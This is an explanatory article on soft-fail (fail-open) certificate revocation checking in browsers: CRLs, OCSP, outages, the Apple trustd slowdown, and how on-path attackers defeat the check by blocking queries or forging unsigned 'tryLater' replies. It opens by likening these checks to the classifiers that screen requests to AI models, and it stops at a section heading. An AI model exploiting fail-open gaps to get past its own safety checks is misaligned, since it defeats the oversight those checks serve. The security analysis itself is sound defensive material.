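# Soft-fail certificate revocation checking as a precedent for fail-open safeguards

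## What is certificate revocation, and what can a browser do when it gets no answer?

Certificate revocation is the cancelling of a website's digital certificate before its expiry date. A certificate is a statement that a public key belongs to a named website, signed by a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browsers trust to sign such statements. If someone steals the private key that goes with a certificate, the CA revokes the certificate, and browsers then need a way to find out. For years, browsers usually queried the CA over the network while the user waited for the page. Many browsers that got no answer carried on as if the certificate were valid, which engineers call soft-fail. Any safeguard that depends on a result from another system, including the classifiers that screen requests to AI models, also needs a rule for whether to proceed when no result arrives.

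### One HTTPS connection

Suppose a user visits a bank's website at bank.example. The browser opens an HTTPS connection, which is encrypted using Transport Layer Security (TLS), and the server sends its certificate. The certificate contains the bank's name, its public key, a serial number, the name of the certificate authority (CA), start and end dates, and the CA's signature over all of these. The server also signs part of the exchange to prove that it holds the matching private key. Because the certificate is public and anyone can copy it, the browser can tell the bank's server from an impostor's only by the private key.

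The rules for judging the certificate come from Cooper, Santesson and colleagues (2008), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile*. The document, better known as RFC 5280, adapts the general certificate format X.509 to the internet. A certificate has to pass four basic tests:

- The signature verifies under the issuing CA's public key.
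- The current time falls between the two dates.
- The issuer's name is the expected one.
- The CA has not revoked the certificate.

A browser comes with the public keys of a limited number of CAs. Those CAs often vouch for others, so in practice the browser runs these tests on a short chain of certificates. It also checks that the name in the bank's certificate matches the address the user typed.

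Three of the four tests need only the certificates, the stored keys and a clock. As Cooper and colleagues note, this means certificates can be sent over untrusted networks and stored unsecured, since any tampering would break the signature. To check for revocation, the browser needs information from outside the certificate, because a CA cannot alter the copies already in circulation. A revoked certificate is therefore byte-for-byte identical to what it was the day before. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), a walk-through from the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, points out that the CA's entry in a separate list is the only record of the change.

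### Why some certificates have to end early

Suppose an attacker breaks into the bank's server and copies the file that holds the private key. The original file stays in place, so the bank may not notice for weeks. The attacker can now present the bank's real certificate from any machine and prove possession of the key. The browser's checks of the signature, name and dates also pass, because the certificate is genuine.

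The bank can make a new key and get a new certificate the same afternoon, but browsers will still accept the old certificate until it expires. According to APNIC, certificates typically lasted one or two years before Let's Encrypt, now the largest CA, introduced a 90-day period. Without revocation, a thief who stole the key in the first month of a two-year certificate could use it for nearly two years.

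CAs also revoke certificates for more routine reasons, such as when a company changes its name, a website closes, an employee leaves the job their certificate was tied to, or the CA finds that it issued a certificate in error. In many of these cases nobody is trying to abuse the old certificate, so little harm is done if a browser doesn't learn that it was revoked. Key theft is harder to handle because the attacker has a working key and a strong reason to keep browsers from learning about the revocation.

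### Revocation lists and single questions

The older way to publish revocations is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a file that the CA signs and issues at regular intervals. It contains the serial number and revocation date of every unexpired certificate the CA has revoked. It also gives its own issue date and a "next update" date, by which the CA promises to issue a new list. To check a certificate, a browser downloads the list from the address given in the certificate, verifies the list's signature and dates, and searches it for the certificate's serial number.

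APNIC reproduces a CRL that Let's Encrypt issued on 22 April 2026, containing 1,562 serial numbers, with the next update due on 1 May. If Let's Encrypt had revoked another certificate on 23 April, a browser holding this list could have kept accepting that certificate until 1 May without breaking any rule. The delay depends on the CA's schedule, which Cooper and colleagues expected to be hourly, daily or weekly. Fetching 1,562 entries to check one certificate is also wasteful. Browsers mostly didn't download CRLs while setting up a connection, because it took too long.

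The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaces the list with a question about one certificate. Its current definition is the work of Santesson, Myers and colleagues (2013), in *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol*. The browser's request identifies the certificate by its serial number, together with hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the CA's name and public key. The CA's server, called the responder, sends back a signed answer with one of three statuses:

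- **Good** means that the CA has revoked no certificate that has this serial number and is still within its dates. This is weaker than it sounds, since the status doesn't guarantee that the CA ever issued such a certificate.
- **Revoked** means that the browser should reject the certificate. A responder may also give this status for a serial number that the CA never issued.
- **Unknown** means that the responder doesn't recognise the certificate, usually because it came from a CA that this responder does not serve. The browser may then try another source, such as a CRL.

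The signature stops anyone between the CA and the browser from turning "revoked" into "good", but it covers only these definitive answers. A responder can also return an error message, such as "tryLater" when it is running but temporarily has no status to give. Error messages are not signed, and Santesson and colleagues warn that an attacker can send false ones.

An OCSP answer also has dates. Although the protocol was built to provide timely information, responders may sign answers in advance and give everyone the same one until it expires, which saves them from signing a new one for each request. In an example that APNIC prints, a responder signed an answer on 13 March 2022 about a certificate that the CA had revoked five days earlier, and the answer stayed valid until 20 March.

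A newer version of the protocol for very large systems makes reuse compulsory for browsers too. In *Updates to Lightweight OCSP Profile for High Volume Environments*, Ito, Wilson and colleagues require clients such as browsers to store valid answers and reject any past their next-update date. Their text is the draft of a standard published in July 2026 as *The Lightweight Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Profile for High-Volume Environments*.

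A responder might sign answers that are valid for seven days. On Monday it signs a "good" answer for a bank's certificate, and a customer's browser stores it. On Tuesday a thief copies the certificate's private key. On Wednesday the bank finds out and the CA revokes the certificate. The customer's browser can still rely on Monday's answer until the following Monday, with every part of the system working as designed. A thief who kept a copy of that answer could also send it to browsers that had never checked the certificate, which Santesson and colleagues describe as a replay attack.

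To defend against replay, the protocol lets the browser put a random number, called a nonce, in its request and check for the same number in the answer. But a responder that signs its answers in advance can't include a nonce that the browser generates later, and Ito and colleagues advise clients not to reject an answer just because the nonce is missing.

So even a check that goes through reports the past. Cooper and colleagues had hoped for more in 2008: once a CA had accepted a report of a stolen key, they wrote, any later query to an online service would reflect it. Answers signed in advance broke that promise. APNIC calls the result "same-week service in a nanosecond world". (OCSP is itself now falling out of use, and in a variant called stapling the website fetches the answer and sends it along with its certificate.)

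### When no answer comes

If the browser has no stored answer, it has to ask a responder. The check can end with a valid "good", a valid "revoked", or neither. The browser may get neither because the responder is down or the network loses the request. It may also receive a reply that is an error message, is out of date, or gives the status "unknown" when the browser has no other source to check. In each of these cases, the browser doesn't know whether the certificate has been revoked, and the user is still waiting for the page to load.

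Two policies are possible, and they differ only in this last case:

| Result of the check | Soft-fail browser | Hard-fail browser |
|---|---|---|
| Good | accepts the certificate | accepts the certificate |
| Revoked | rejects the certificate | rejects the certificate |
| No answer | accepts the certificate | rejects the certificate |

Soft-fail means accepting the certificate when the revocation check gets no answer, and hard-fail means rejecting it. Both kinds of browser block the page if they receive a signed "revoked" response, so they behave the same way when every responder is up and nobody on the network interferes with the check.

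In the terms engineers use for safeguards in general, soft-fail is fail-open and hard-fail is fail-closed. A safeguard is fail-open if the action goes ahead when the safeguard can't return a result, and fail-closed if the action stops. An electric door lock that releases in a power cut is fail-open, and one that stays locked is fail-closed. "Fail-safe" is less useful because its meaning depends on which danger the speaker has in mind. APNIC, which does not favor soft-fail, at one point uses "fail-safe" for software that keeps trusting revoked certificates.

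The standards don't settle which policy a browser should follow, though they come close in places. The fourth test in Cooper and colleagues' procedure requires that the certificate not be revoked at the current time. This could be read strictly to mean that a browser with no revocation data must reject the certificate, because it hasn't established that the certificate passes the test.

But the same document has a separate procedure for determining a certificate's status from CRLs, which starts from the opposite assumption, that the certificate is unrevoked, and checks the available lists for evidence that it has been revoked. If the lists don't settle the matter, the procedure returns UNDETERMINED, with no instruction to treat that result as a pass or a failure. The procedure also assumes that the browser already has all the lists it needs in local storage, so it barely covers the case of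 an unreachable server.

The document's security notes read more like a description of a trade-off than a rule. Cooper and colleagues write that when revocation information is late or unavailable, the assurance that a certificate gives is "clearly reduced". They add that software which omits revocation checking gives less assurance than software which supports it, which suggests they did not mean to forbid the omission. They also leave it to local policy to decide how recent a revocation list must be. The standard is probably best read as letting software developers decide how to handle missing answers, though it never states this outright and the strict reading remains possible.

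The OCSP documents have a similar gap. According to Santesson and colleagues, a client that has sent a request "suspends acceptance of the certificates in question" until the responder replies. Taken literally, this is hard-fail with no time limit, and a browser that followed it would show a blank page for as long as the responder stayed down. They later suggest that a client unable to connect could fall back on CRLs. Ito and colleagues say the client may try to fetch the CRL after a timeout and a number of retries, both of which the client's operator sets locally. They give no rule for when that attempt also fails, which it easily might, since whatever cut the browser off from the responder may have cut it off from the CRL server too.

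### An attacker on the path

A missing answer can be an accident, but an attacker can also cause it. An on-path attacker is someone who can read, change or drop the victim's network traffic.

An attacker in a café can set up a small router that broadcasts the café's own network name. If a customer's laptop joins this false access point, everything it sends or receives passes through the attacker's router. HTTPS exists largely to protect against attackers in this position. The attacker can cut off the customer's connection to bank.example or pass the encrypted traffic along unread, but can't pose as the bank without the bank's private key.

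Suppose the attacker has the stolen key and the CA revoked the certificate weeks ago, so every old "good" answer has expired. When the customer visits bank.example, the false access point replies in the bank's place with the bank's real certificate. The browser finds the signature, dates and names valid, then sends its OCSP query through the same access point.

The attacker cannot forge a signed "good" response, but the query is unencrypted, so the attacker can recognise and block it, as APNIC describes. A forged "tryLater" response would also work. Either way, the check ends without an answer, and from the laptop a blocked query looks the same as one sent to a responder that is down.

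## Why did browsers accept certificates they could not check?

Browser developers and CAs knew early on that an attacker could block a revocation check. In June 2010, a participant on a Mozilla mailing list complained that treating a failed check like a successful one "is not a feature, it's a vulnerability". Paul Tiemann, then chief technology officer of the CA DigiCert, agreed that this was bad, but argued in *Handling OCSP check failures* (2010) that treating a failed check like a revocation would be worse, because CAs had revoked only a tiny minority of certificates.

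Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, scanned the web's servers and found that CAs had revoked a little over 0.6% of the certificates still in use. Suppose one check in ten fails for ordinary reasons, which is about the rate Mozilla measured in test versions of Firefox, according to Insufficient Coffee's *CRLite* (2020), a reprint of a Mozilla blog post. Out of 10,000 checks, 1,000 would fail, and about six of those would involve a revoked certificate. A hard-fail browser would therefore block about 994 good certificates to stop six revoked ones, and some of the six would belong to genuine sites whose owners forgot to install the new certificate on every machine.

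This assumes that checks fail at random. An attacker with a revoked certificate blocks the checks that would have exposed it, so even if attacks cause few failed checks overall, accepting that certificate isn't safe. The argument over soft-fail was largely about whether browser makers should plan for random failures or deliberate ones.

### Checks that fail by accident

Tiemann listed other ways a check can fail without an attack, besides lost requests and out-of-date replies. The browser may be unable to find the responder's network address. The responder may refuse the connection, or accept it and then be too busy to reply. Its reply may also be malformed or signed with the wrong key.

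Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, argued for soft-fail over several years on his blog, ImperialViolet. In *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), he called soft-fail the only viable option, although he also thought it useless against attackers. He wrote that the internet is noisy, so a browser that rejects certificates whenever it can't reach a responder will show its users more random errors.

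Some of the failures are predictable. A hotel's Wi-Fi often has a captive portal, a page where guests must log in before they can reach other sites. As Langley explained in ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), the login page often uses HTTPS, while the network blocks all other sites, including the CA's responder. A hard-fail browser couldn't show the login page without an answer from the responder, and it couldn't reach the responder until the guest had logged in.

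Security software developer Steve Gibson argued in his company GRC's *Security Certificate Revocation Awareness* that if browsers had always enforced revocation checks, the designers of captive portals would have let the checks through. That seems right, since a portal only has to allow traffic to the responder for its own certificate. But by the time anyone seriously proposed hard-fail, hotels and airports had already installed portals that worked only because browsers were lenient, so the years of soft-fail had made switching harder.

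### Outages and attacks on responders

A CA's responder handles revocation checks for every site the CA has certified. In the ImperialViolet post *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), Langley imagined that Verisign, one of the largest CAs, corrupted its revocation database and went down for six hours to rebuild it. If browsers rejected certificates they could not check, large parts of the HTTPS web would go down too. He thought such an outage would damage the reputation of web security so badly that sites would hesitate to use HTTPS at all, leaving their visitors worse off than under soft-fail.

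Stored revocation responses would let a browser check some certificates when it could not reach the revocation server, but Firefox kept them only until the user restarted it, and someone visiting a site for the first time had none for that site.

Responders did go down in practice. *Certificate revocation and the performance of OCSP* (Duncan, 2013) reported on about 40 that Netcraft, an internet monitoring company, had been testing from 11 places in Europe and North America. Over four months, only a handful of connections to Verisign's responder failed. More than 6% of requests failed at one of the responders run by StartCom, a smaller CA. All three of GeoTrust's servers went down in a single event, for between 48 and 104 minutes. Duncan concluded that browsers would struggle to justify hard-fail until the CAs had a strong record of both speed and reliability.

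Hard-fail would also give attackers a reason to cause outages. To take a bank offline, an attacker normally has to flood the bank's own servers with traffic (a denial-of-service attack). If browsers refused every certificate they couldn't check, the attacker could flood the CA's responder instead, which would also take all the CA's other customers offline. Tiemann called this a denial-of-service amplifier and asked whether every small CA would need a global network big enough to absorb such an attack.

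Owners of large websites had noticed the same danger. In September 2011, a contributor to the mailing-list thread *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail* explained why Firefox didn't hard-fail. These owners had told Mozilla that if it did, they would seriously consider asking for certificates without a responder address. Their sites were under constant attack and had defences to match, but few if any CAs had defences as strong. If they had done so, browsers would have had no responder to ask about some of the most visited sites on the web, so a stricter rule could have led to fewer checks.

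Money was also an issue. The CA pays for the responder, but sites and their visitors suffer when it fails. Langley doubted that CAs could afford the capacity that hard-fail would require. Sullivan, of Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for other sites, wrote in *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters* that CAs specialise in trust and accountability and aren't necessarily good at running infrastructure that must never go down.

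Unreliable responders justified soft-fail, but soft-fail also contributed to the problem by giving certificate authorities (CAs) little reason to fix them. Sullivan reported that some CAs had outages lasting several days without affecting the sites that used their certificates. In 2017 his team found that about one in six requests to one CA's responders failed because some of the servers were broken. The CA hadn't known. Under hard-fail, its customers would have told it within minutes.

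### Delay and privacy

Even a successful check makes the user wait, and published figures for that wait vary widely. In 2012 Langley put the median for a successful OCSP check at about 300 milliseconds and the mean at nearly a second, which implies that a minority of checks were very slow. In *Measuring the Latency and Pervasiveness of TLS Certificate Revocation*, Zhu, Amann and Heidemann reported a median of about 20 milliseconds from traffic they recorded in 2015. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) gave a median of 100 milliseconds for Firefox.

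The drop from 300 to 20 was fairly clearly caused by the use of content delivery networks (CDNs), companies that keep copies of data on servers close to users. Many CAs had moved their OCSP traffic to CDNs by 2015, and Zhu and colleagues found that CDNs handled 94% of the queries they saw.

The later rise to 100 probably doesn't mean that responders got slower again. Zhu and colleagues recorded traffic where the University of California, Berkeley, connects to the internet, and users there had fast connections and were close to CDN servers. When the researchers sent their own test queries from a second university, the median was only 6.6 milliseconds. They also started timing when a computer opened its connection to the responder, which leaves out the time spent looking up the responder's address. About a quarter of the queries reused an open connection, and those took less than half as long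 as the rest.

Mozilla measured how long revocation checks delayed the TLS handshake, the exchange that sets up an encrypted connection, for Firefox users in general. Many of them presumably had slower connections than a university does. The contrast already existed in 2015, when Mozilla put a successful check at about 350 milliseconds and estimated that 15% of checks timed out. So CDNs made checks much faster for people near a CDN server, but many others still waited noticeably.

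The median also doesn't show the worst cases. In the Firefox measurements that Insufficient Coffee published in 2020, 9.9% of OCSP queries reached the browser's time limit. Those users waited one second for the page to start loading and got no revocation information.

OCSP checking also reduces privacy, because each query reveals to the CA the user's network address and which site the user is about to visit. The query is unencrypted, so the user's internet provider and anyone else along the route can read it too. Encrypting it is difficult because, as the security researcher Scott Helme pointed out, the responder would then need its own certificate, and the browser would have to check whether that certificate had been revoked.

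A soft-fail browser sends the same query as a hard-fail browser and waits for the same answer, so delay and privacy, which are sometimes listed as reasons for soft-fail, are reasons not to check at all. Langley drew that conclusion in 2012, when he announced that Chrome planned to stop making most online checks. By 2017 Firefox was the only major browser that still made them by default for ordinary certificates, according to Mozilla's *Disable OCSP fetching for domain-validated certificates on nightly*. Mozilla turned them off in its test version that year, but turned them back on in August because it wasn't ready to make the change for everyone.

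### Who gets the blame

If only one browser adopts hard-fail and a responder goes down, a page that won't open in that browser still opens in its competitors, and users are likely to conclude that the strict browser is broken. Liu and colleagues, who favoured hard-fail, also noted that a browser that follows the rules seems unable to load a page that an incorrect browser loads. They thought developers chose soft-fail so that their reputation for reliability wouldn't depend on a large number of outside CAs.

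In 2017, some of Microsoft's cloud servers were sending incorrect OCSP answers along with their certificates, and Firefox users couldn't reach many sites. Although the servers were at fault, the quick fix was to turn off the relevant check in Firefox. Mozilla then considered accepting certificates in such cases "as Chrome does", and its developers labelled the issue as a matter of parity with Chrome and Edge.

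Browser makers hear about nearly every certificate they wrongly block but almost none that they wrongly accept. If a browser accepts a revoked certificate from an attacker, the page looks normal, and the victim may lose money weeks later without ever connecting the loss to that visit. These attacks are also rare, because the attacker needs both a stolen key and control over the victim's network traffic.

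The same problem discouraged site owners from revoking certificates. Liu and colleagues described how administrators saw no need to revoke certificates because browsers rarely checked for revocation, while browser makers saw no need to check because revocations were rare. Each side's choice was fairly reasonable given what the other was doing.

### The case for hard-fail

Some people in the industry thought browsers should end the standoff by rejecting certificates they could not check. Eddy Nigg of StartCom answered Tiemann's list of failures by saying that most of them "really shouldn't happen", because CAs operate critical infrastructure and are responsible for keeping it running. Netcraft later measured a 6% failure rate at one of StartCom's own responders, but StartCom's service improved significantly in early 2013 after it moved to the CDN Akamai, so the problem was fixable.

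Liu and colleagues argued that hard-fail would speed up such improvements, because customers would complain or leave if a CA's outage took their sites offline. This is plausible, and it addresses Sullivan's worry about missing feedback. But it works only if all the major browsers switch together, since otherwise the customers can tell their visitors to use a different browser. It also works only if sites can't avoid the check by asking for certificates with no responder address, as the large sites had threatened to do.

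Firefox already put milder pressure on CAs by withholding the green address bar, a mark of the more expensive extended validation certificates, when it couldn't complete an OCSP check. The site still loaded, but its owner lost the green bar they had paid for. As Nigg noted, CAs that sold these certificates had to run a responder if they wanted Firefox to show the bar. This did little for users who didn't notice that the bar was missing.

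Another compromise was a warning that users could dismiss. Tiemann suggested that a browser should try the CRL when OCSP failed and warn the user only if the CRL check failed too. He had seen a check with no override cause trouble for companies that blocked outgoing web traffic from their mail servers, because Microsoft's Exchange 2010 mail server wouldn't let administrators assign a certificate until it had received a "good" answer. Sullivan objected that most warnings would be false alarms. People who see many false alarms learn to click through them, so an attacker's victim would probably click through the real warning too.

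Liu and colleagues responded to the danger of a single point of failure by noting that signed OCSP responses and CRLs are reusable, so CAs can distribute them through CDNs. CDNs are built to absorb heavy traffic and attacks. StartCom's improvement and the fall in delay that Zhu and colleagues measured both support this argument.

But CDNs fail too. In Netcraft's tests, GlobalSign's responders were down for at least 45 minutes because of outages at Cloudflare, their CDN. Many CAs also use the same CDN. *Reliable and Decentralized Certificate Revocation via DNS* (2025), which proposes publishing revocations through the internet's address-lookup system, reports that Akamai serves 62% of all revocation responses. In the 2015 traffic from Berkeley, Akamai hosted five of the ten busiest responders, which together received about 27% of the queries. The two studies measured different things, so the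 comparison is loose, but it suggests that the traffic has become more concentrated.

With hard-fail, a long Akamai outage could therefore block sites certified by many CAs at once, whereas Langley's imagined disaster involved only one. The 62% figure is a share of responses, not sites, so an outage wouldn't necessarily take 62% of sites offline, and stored answers would protect some users for a while. Akamai may also be more reliable than the servers it replaced, since the CA Entrust used it and had no downtime in Netcraft's tests. CDNs probably made outages rarer but made the worst possible outage larger.

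The most direct evidence for hard-fail came from Gibson, who reported in April 2014 that GRC had always kept Firefox's optional hard-fail setting on and had "never encountered a single false positive". This is hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 10% or 15%, but there are possible explanations. A query that misses a one-second limit may still succeed within two, and Firefox at that time seems to have waited longer than it did in 2020. The sites that GRC's staff visited may mostly have used large CAs with good responders. GRC was also just one company, and its staff had the technical skill to work around a captive portal without much trouble.

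Other users had more trouble with hard-fail. Firefox 83 to 85 couldn't open websites when users combined it with strict encryption of address lookups, according to Mozilla's *Websites cannot be accessed with security.OCSP.require=true and network.trr.mode=3*. This was probably because Firefox needed the lookup service to find the responder, but had to reach the responder before it could verify the lookup service. A user of LibreWolf, a variant of Firefox, turned hard-fail off in a change titled *browser: gracefully handle OCSP outages*.

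Gibson's experience shows that hard-fail was workable for some people with good connections, but not that a browser maker could have imposed it on hundreds of millions of users. For a company acting alone, soft-fail was the sensible choice. The stronger criticism is that browser makers and CAs never agreed on a date by which responders had to be reliable enough for everyone to switch.

### Apple's slow responder

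Soft-fail also does not specify how long to wait before giving up on a check. This became a problem for Apple's customers on 12 November 2020, the day the company released macOS Big Sur, a new version of its Mac operating system.

When a user opens an application on a Mac, a background program called trustd may ask Apple's OCSP responder whether Apple has revoked the developer's certificate. On the afternoon of the macOS Big Sur launch in 2020, applications began taking minutes to open and whole machines slowed down. Daring Fireball's *MacOS Big Sur Launch Overwhelmed Apple’s CDN* (2020) quotes an Ars Technica report that the trouble also affected people still using older versions of macOS. Apple later confirmed that the certificate checks were involved and blamed a server configuration issue and a problem with its CDN, according to Axios' *Apple’s Big Sur release causes headaches* (2020).

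The check was soft-fail, so trustd let an application open if the Mac was offline or something blocked its route to the responder. But that day the responder was reachable and very slow. SentinelOne's *What Happened to My Mac?* explains that trustd kept waiting for an answer, so the application didn't open. For users, the soft-fail check had become almost hard-fail.

The developer Jeff Johnson worked out what was happening with a program that shows and blocks a Mac's network connections. In posts collected in *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020), he reported that blocking trustd's connection to the responder fixed the problem. Disconnecting the Mac from the internet worked too. Both fixes worked because they made the responder completely unavailable to the Mac, which was the failure Apple had planned for. The slowdown lasted a few hours.

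Within days, Apple promised to add strong protections against server failure, an encrypted protocol for the checks and a way for users to opt out, according to *Last Week on My Mac* (2020) by The Eclectic Light Company, a blog about Macs. In March 2023 the blog was still waiting for the opt-out. Apple's *Safely open apps on your Mac* now describes the company's separate check for known malware as encrypted and resilient to server failures, but doesn't make the same claim for the certificate check.

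A time limit would have spared Apple's users most of the trouble, but choosing one involves a trade-off. For a long time, Firefox waited two seconds for ordinary certificates and ten seconds for extended validation ones, according to Mozilla's *add preferences to configure OCSP timeout values*. In 2017 Mozilla tried one second for ordinary certificates in its test versions, because about 90% of queries succeeded within that time. With that limit, Firefox would accept a revoked certificate under soft-fail if the "revoked" answer took a second and a half to arrive, while hard-fail would have blocked good sites with slow responders. Mozilla's developers found that the change improved connection times by only about 2%.

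A browser maker also has to decide what counts as no answer. By 2021, according to Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox*, Firefox accepted a certificate when the responder did not reply, but showed an error if it returned "unknown" or "tryLater", even with hard-fail turned off. An attacker could therefore have avoided the error by dropping the query instead of forging a "tryLater" message.

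## What could a soft-fail check stop, and what could it not?

A soft-fail browser rejects a revoked certificate only if it receives the CA's answer, so its protection depends on whether an attacker can block that answer. In a 2014 ImperialViolet post, Langley considered where on the network the attacker might be. He started from the fact that a thief with a website's private key must intercept a visitor's traffic to that site to use the key against them.

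An attacker who can intercept the revocation query has up to three ways around the check, depending on the attacker's position: block the query, replay a "good" answer that the CA signed before revoking the certificate, or get a new certificate and stop using the revoked one.

| Attacker's position | Block the check? | Replay an old "good" answer? | Get a new certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the user | Yes | Yes, but has no need to | Rarely |
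| In control of a country's links | Yes | Yes, but has no need to | Rarely, for a foreign site |
| Near the website's server | Rarely | Yes, until it expires | Yes |
| In control of the domain name | Rarely | Yes, until it expires | Yes |

### Attackers near the user

In the simplest case, the attacker in the café can drop a customer's OCSP query. An internet provider can drop its customers' queries too, and so can a government that controls the cables in and out of a country. Langley gave the example of Syria trying to intercept connections to Facebook.

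These attackers would usually struggle to get a new certificate. A CA tests whether an applicant controls a domain by contacting the domain, and that traffic doesn't normally pass through the café's network, or through the country's if the website is hosted abroad. But they don't need a new certificate, because the browser will accept the revoked one if they block the query.

When Google's plan to drop online revocation checks became public in February 2012, Ralph Holz objected on an Electronic Frontier Foundation mailing list. He argued that OCSP would still work unless the attacker could block the user's traffic "right at your gateway". Langley (2012) replied in *State of SSL-brokenness* by tracing the path of the traffic outward from the user.

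The user's internet provider carries both the connection to the website and the OCSP query. Beyond the provider, the two may cross different backbone networks, the large networks that link providers together. A backbone operator who sees only the website traffic can still announce false routes to the provider, which then sends the OCSP traffic through the operator's network too. Only an attacker on a smaller network close to the website's server lacks this option.

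### Attackers near the server

In the 2011 ImperialViolet post, Langley wrote that revocation "will actually work" against an attacker close to the server. Such an attacker sees everything visitors send to the site, but each visitor's OCSP query goes to the CA by another route, so the CA's "revoked" answer gets through and the browser blocks the page. This concession matters because an attacker near the server can reach all of the site's visitors, while one in a café can reach only a few.

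He soon qualified it in the 2012 ImperialViolet post that announced Chrome's plan. He wrote that checks "can be effective" against an attacker near the server, but added that such an attacker could get certificates from many CAs and switch between them. By 2014 he had concluded that soft-fail doesn't work against this attacker either. He applied the same reasoning to an attacker who hijacks the domain name, for example by persuading the registrar (the company that manages the name's registration) to point it at the attacker's own machine.

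One of Langley's reasons was the replay attack, in which the attacker staples an old "good" answer to the revoked certificate so that the browser has no need to ask the CA. Mutton (2014) reports in *Certificate revocation*, an analysis for Netcraft, that industry rules let an answer stay valid for up to ten days. Langley noted that owners usually notice and fix a domain hijacking before the old answer expires.

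His other reason was that these attackers can get new certificates. At the time, a CA typically checked control of a domain by sending an email or looking for a special page on the site. Someone who controls the site's traffic can pass that check and get a genuine certificate for their own key. The owner may find out and have the certificate revoked, but the attacker can get another from a different CA in the same way.

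Each new certificate also comes with a new "good" answer. Suppose the attacker gets a certificate on Monday, along with an answer valid for seven days, and the CA revokes the certificate on Tuesday. The attacker can keep stapling Monday's answer until the following Monday, which leaves six days to find another CA. Langley thought this could go on for "weeks and weeks" if the owner couldn't regain control of the site.

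Replay alone wouldn't justify dropping the 2011 concession, because it stops working within days. A thief using a certificate that the CA revoked a month ago has no valid "good" answer left to staple. The argument from new certificates has no such time limit, but it isn't really an argument against soft-fail, because a hard-fail browser would also accept the new certificate, whose status is good. The main weakness near the server is that the attacker can pass the CA's test for issuing certificates, which no policy on missing answers can fix.

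Langley admitted that soft-fail checking could still help in some cases. For example, a website may run servers in several places, and the attacker may sit in front of only one, a server that no CA contacts when it tests control of the domain. This attacker can't get a new certificate or easily block visitors' revocation queries, so soft-fail would work once the old "good" answer had expired. Langley thought that having to invent such a case showed how little the check was worth.

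Large sites do run servers in many places, so the situation is less strange than he made it sound. But the attacker would also need the stolen key and would have to keep using it after the CA had revoked the certificate. Even then, the attacker could try to flood the responder until it stopped answering, but that would be expensive against a responder on a large CDN, and other people would notice.

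### Answers on an ordinary day and answers during an attack

In the 2012 post, Langley compared soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". He wrote that such a belt is worthless, even if it holds 99% of the time, because it works only when nobody needs it.

A safeguard's value depends on the probability that its check gets an answer during an attack. Uptime figures measure the probability that it gets an answer on any given connection. The comparison rests on the difference between these two probabilities.

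Suppose browsers make 10 million connections, of which 100 are attacks using a revoked certificate, and 99% of revocation checks get an answer. (The 99% is generous, since Mozilla measured a failure rate of 10% or more.) If failed checks are unrelated to attacks, the browsers get a "revoked" answer for about 99 of the 100 attacks and stop them. If every attacker blocks the check, the browsers stop none of the attacks.

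The overall success rate barely changes between these two cases. With random failures, 9,900,000 checks get an answer. If all 100 attackers block their checks, and the other connections fail at the usual 1%, then 9,899,901 do. The rate falls from 99% to 98.999%, which no operator would notice among the ordinary ups and downs of the internet. This is because the overall rate is an average in which attacks have almost no weight:

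P(answer) = P(attack) × P(answer | attack) + P(no attack) × P(answer | no attack)

In this example P(attack) is 0.00001, so any change in P(answer | attack) would move P(answer) by at most a thousandth of a percentage point. More reliable responders also don't make soft-fail safer against an attacker who blocks the check. If CAs raised the success rate from 99% to 99.99%, browsers would catch about one more attack in every hundred when failures are random, but still none when the attacker blocks the check. The move to CDNs, for example, did not prevent deliberate blocking.

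Security engineers have long drawn this distinction. In his foreword to the textbook *Security Engineering*, Schneier uses "Murphy's computer" for a system that has to cope with random errors. He contrasts it with "Satan's computer", a phrase he takes from Anderson and Needham. Their paper *Programming Satan's Computer* describes a machine that gives wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment". A 99% success rate is strong evidence of how a check behaves on Murphy's computer, but very weak evidence of how it behaves on Satan's.

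Real attackers may fall between the two extremes. If half of the 100 attackers didn't bother to block the check, soft-fail would stop about 50 attacks. Its value therefore depended partly on how much effort it took to block a check.

### The unsigned "try later" reply

In 2009, the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike showed that OCSP checks were easy to get around. He had obtained certificates with a null character in the name, which some software misread as certificates for other sites. He worried that CAs would discover and revoke them, so he looked for a way to defeat the check.

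Marlinspike (2009), in *Defeating OCSP With The Character '3'*, explained that an OCSP reply starts with a field that gives the outcome of the request. If the outcome is "successful", the reply must also contain the certificate's status and a signature over it. The signature doesn't cover the outcome field, and an error reply can leave out the signed part, so an attacker can send any of the error codes.

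Most of these codes sounded "kind of bad" to Marlinspike, but code 3, "tryLater", didn't suggest that anything was wrong with the certificate. He found that most software accepted it without warning the user. He then had sslsniff, his tool for intercepting encrypted connections, watch for OCSP queries about the certificates it was using and automatically reply "tryLater". An attacker with sslsniff could then get past a soft-fail check without extra effort, so it was hard to count on attackers forgetting about the check.

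Marlinspike also emailed Mozilla about the problem, and bsterne copied the email into a Mozilla bug report, *OCSP bypass with tryLater in responseStatus*. One developer agreed that leaving the main result of a response unsigned was "truly bizarre", but thought that Firefox's reaction to such a reply was a matter of policy.

About two years later, another developer pointed out that an attacker who can forge a "tryLater" reply can also drop the real one, so the forgery gave the attacker no new power over a soft-fail browser. The developer saw the real problem as the model itself, because checking worked only if browsers were strict by default, and too many things prevented that. Mozilla, which had first rated the bug critical, lowered the rating in steps and eventually closed the report as invalid.

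In October 2009, people on a Mozilla mailing list discussed whether Firefox should at least reject replies that looked wrong, such as those with a bad signature. One participant answered that anyone who can tamper with a reply can also block it, and that a blocked reply looks exactly like a network fault. The stricter rule would therefore stop only a careless attacker. It would also let someone who could tamper with a CA's replies make that CA's customers unreachable without stealing any keys.

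In the 2013 version of the OCSP standard, Santesson and colleagues list false error messages as a denial-of-service risk, meaning that an attacker could use them to keep people out of a site. This applies to a client that refuses a certificate until it gets an answer. A soft-fail client accepts the certificate when the check returns an error, so an attacker with a revoked certificate can use the same false message to get it accepted.

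### Lists downloaded before the attack

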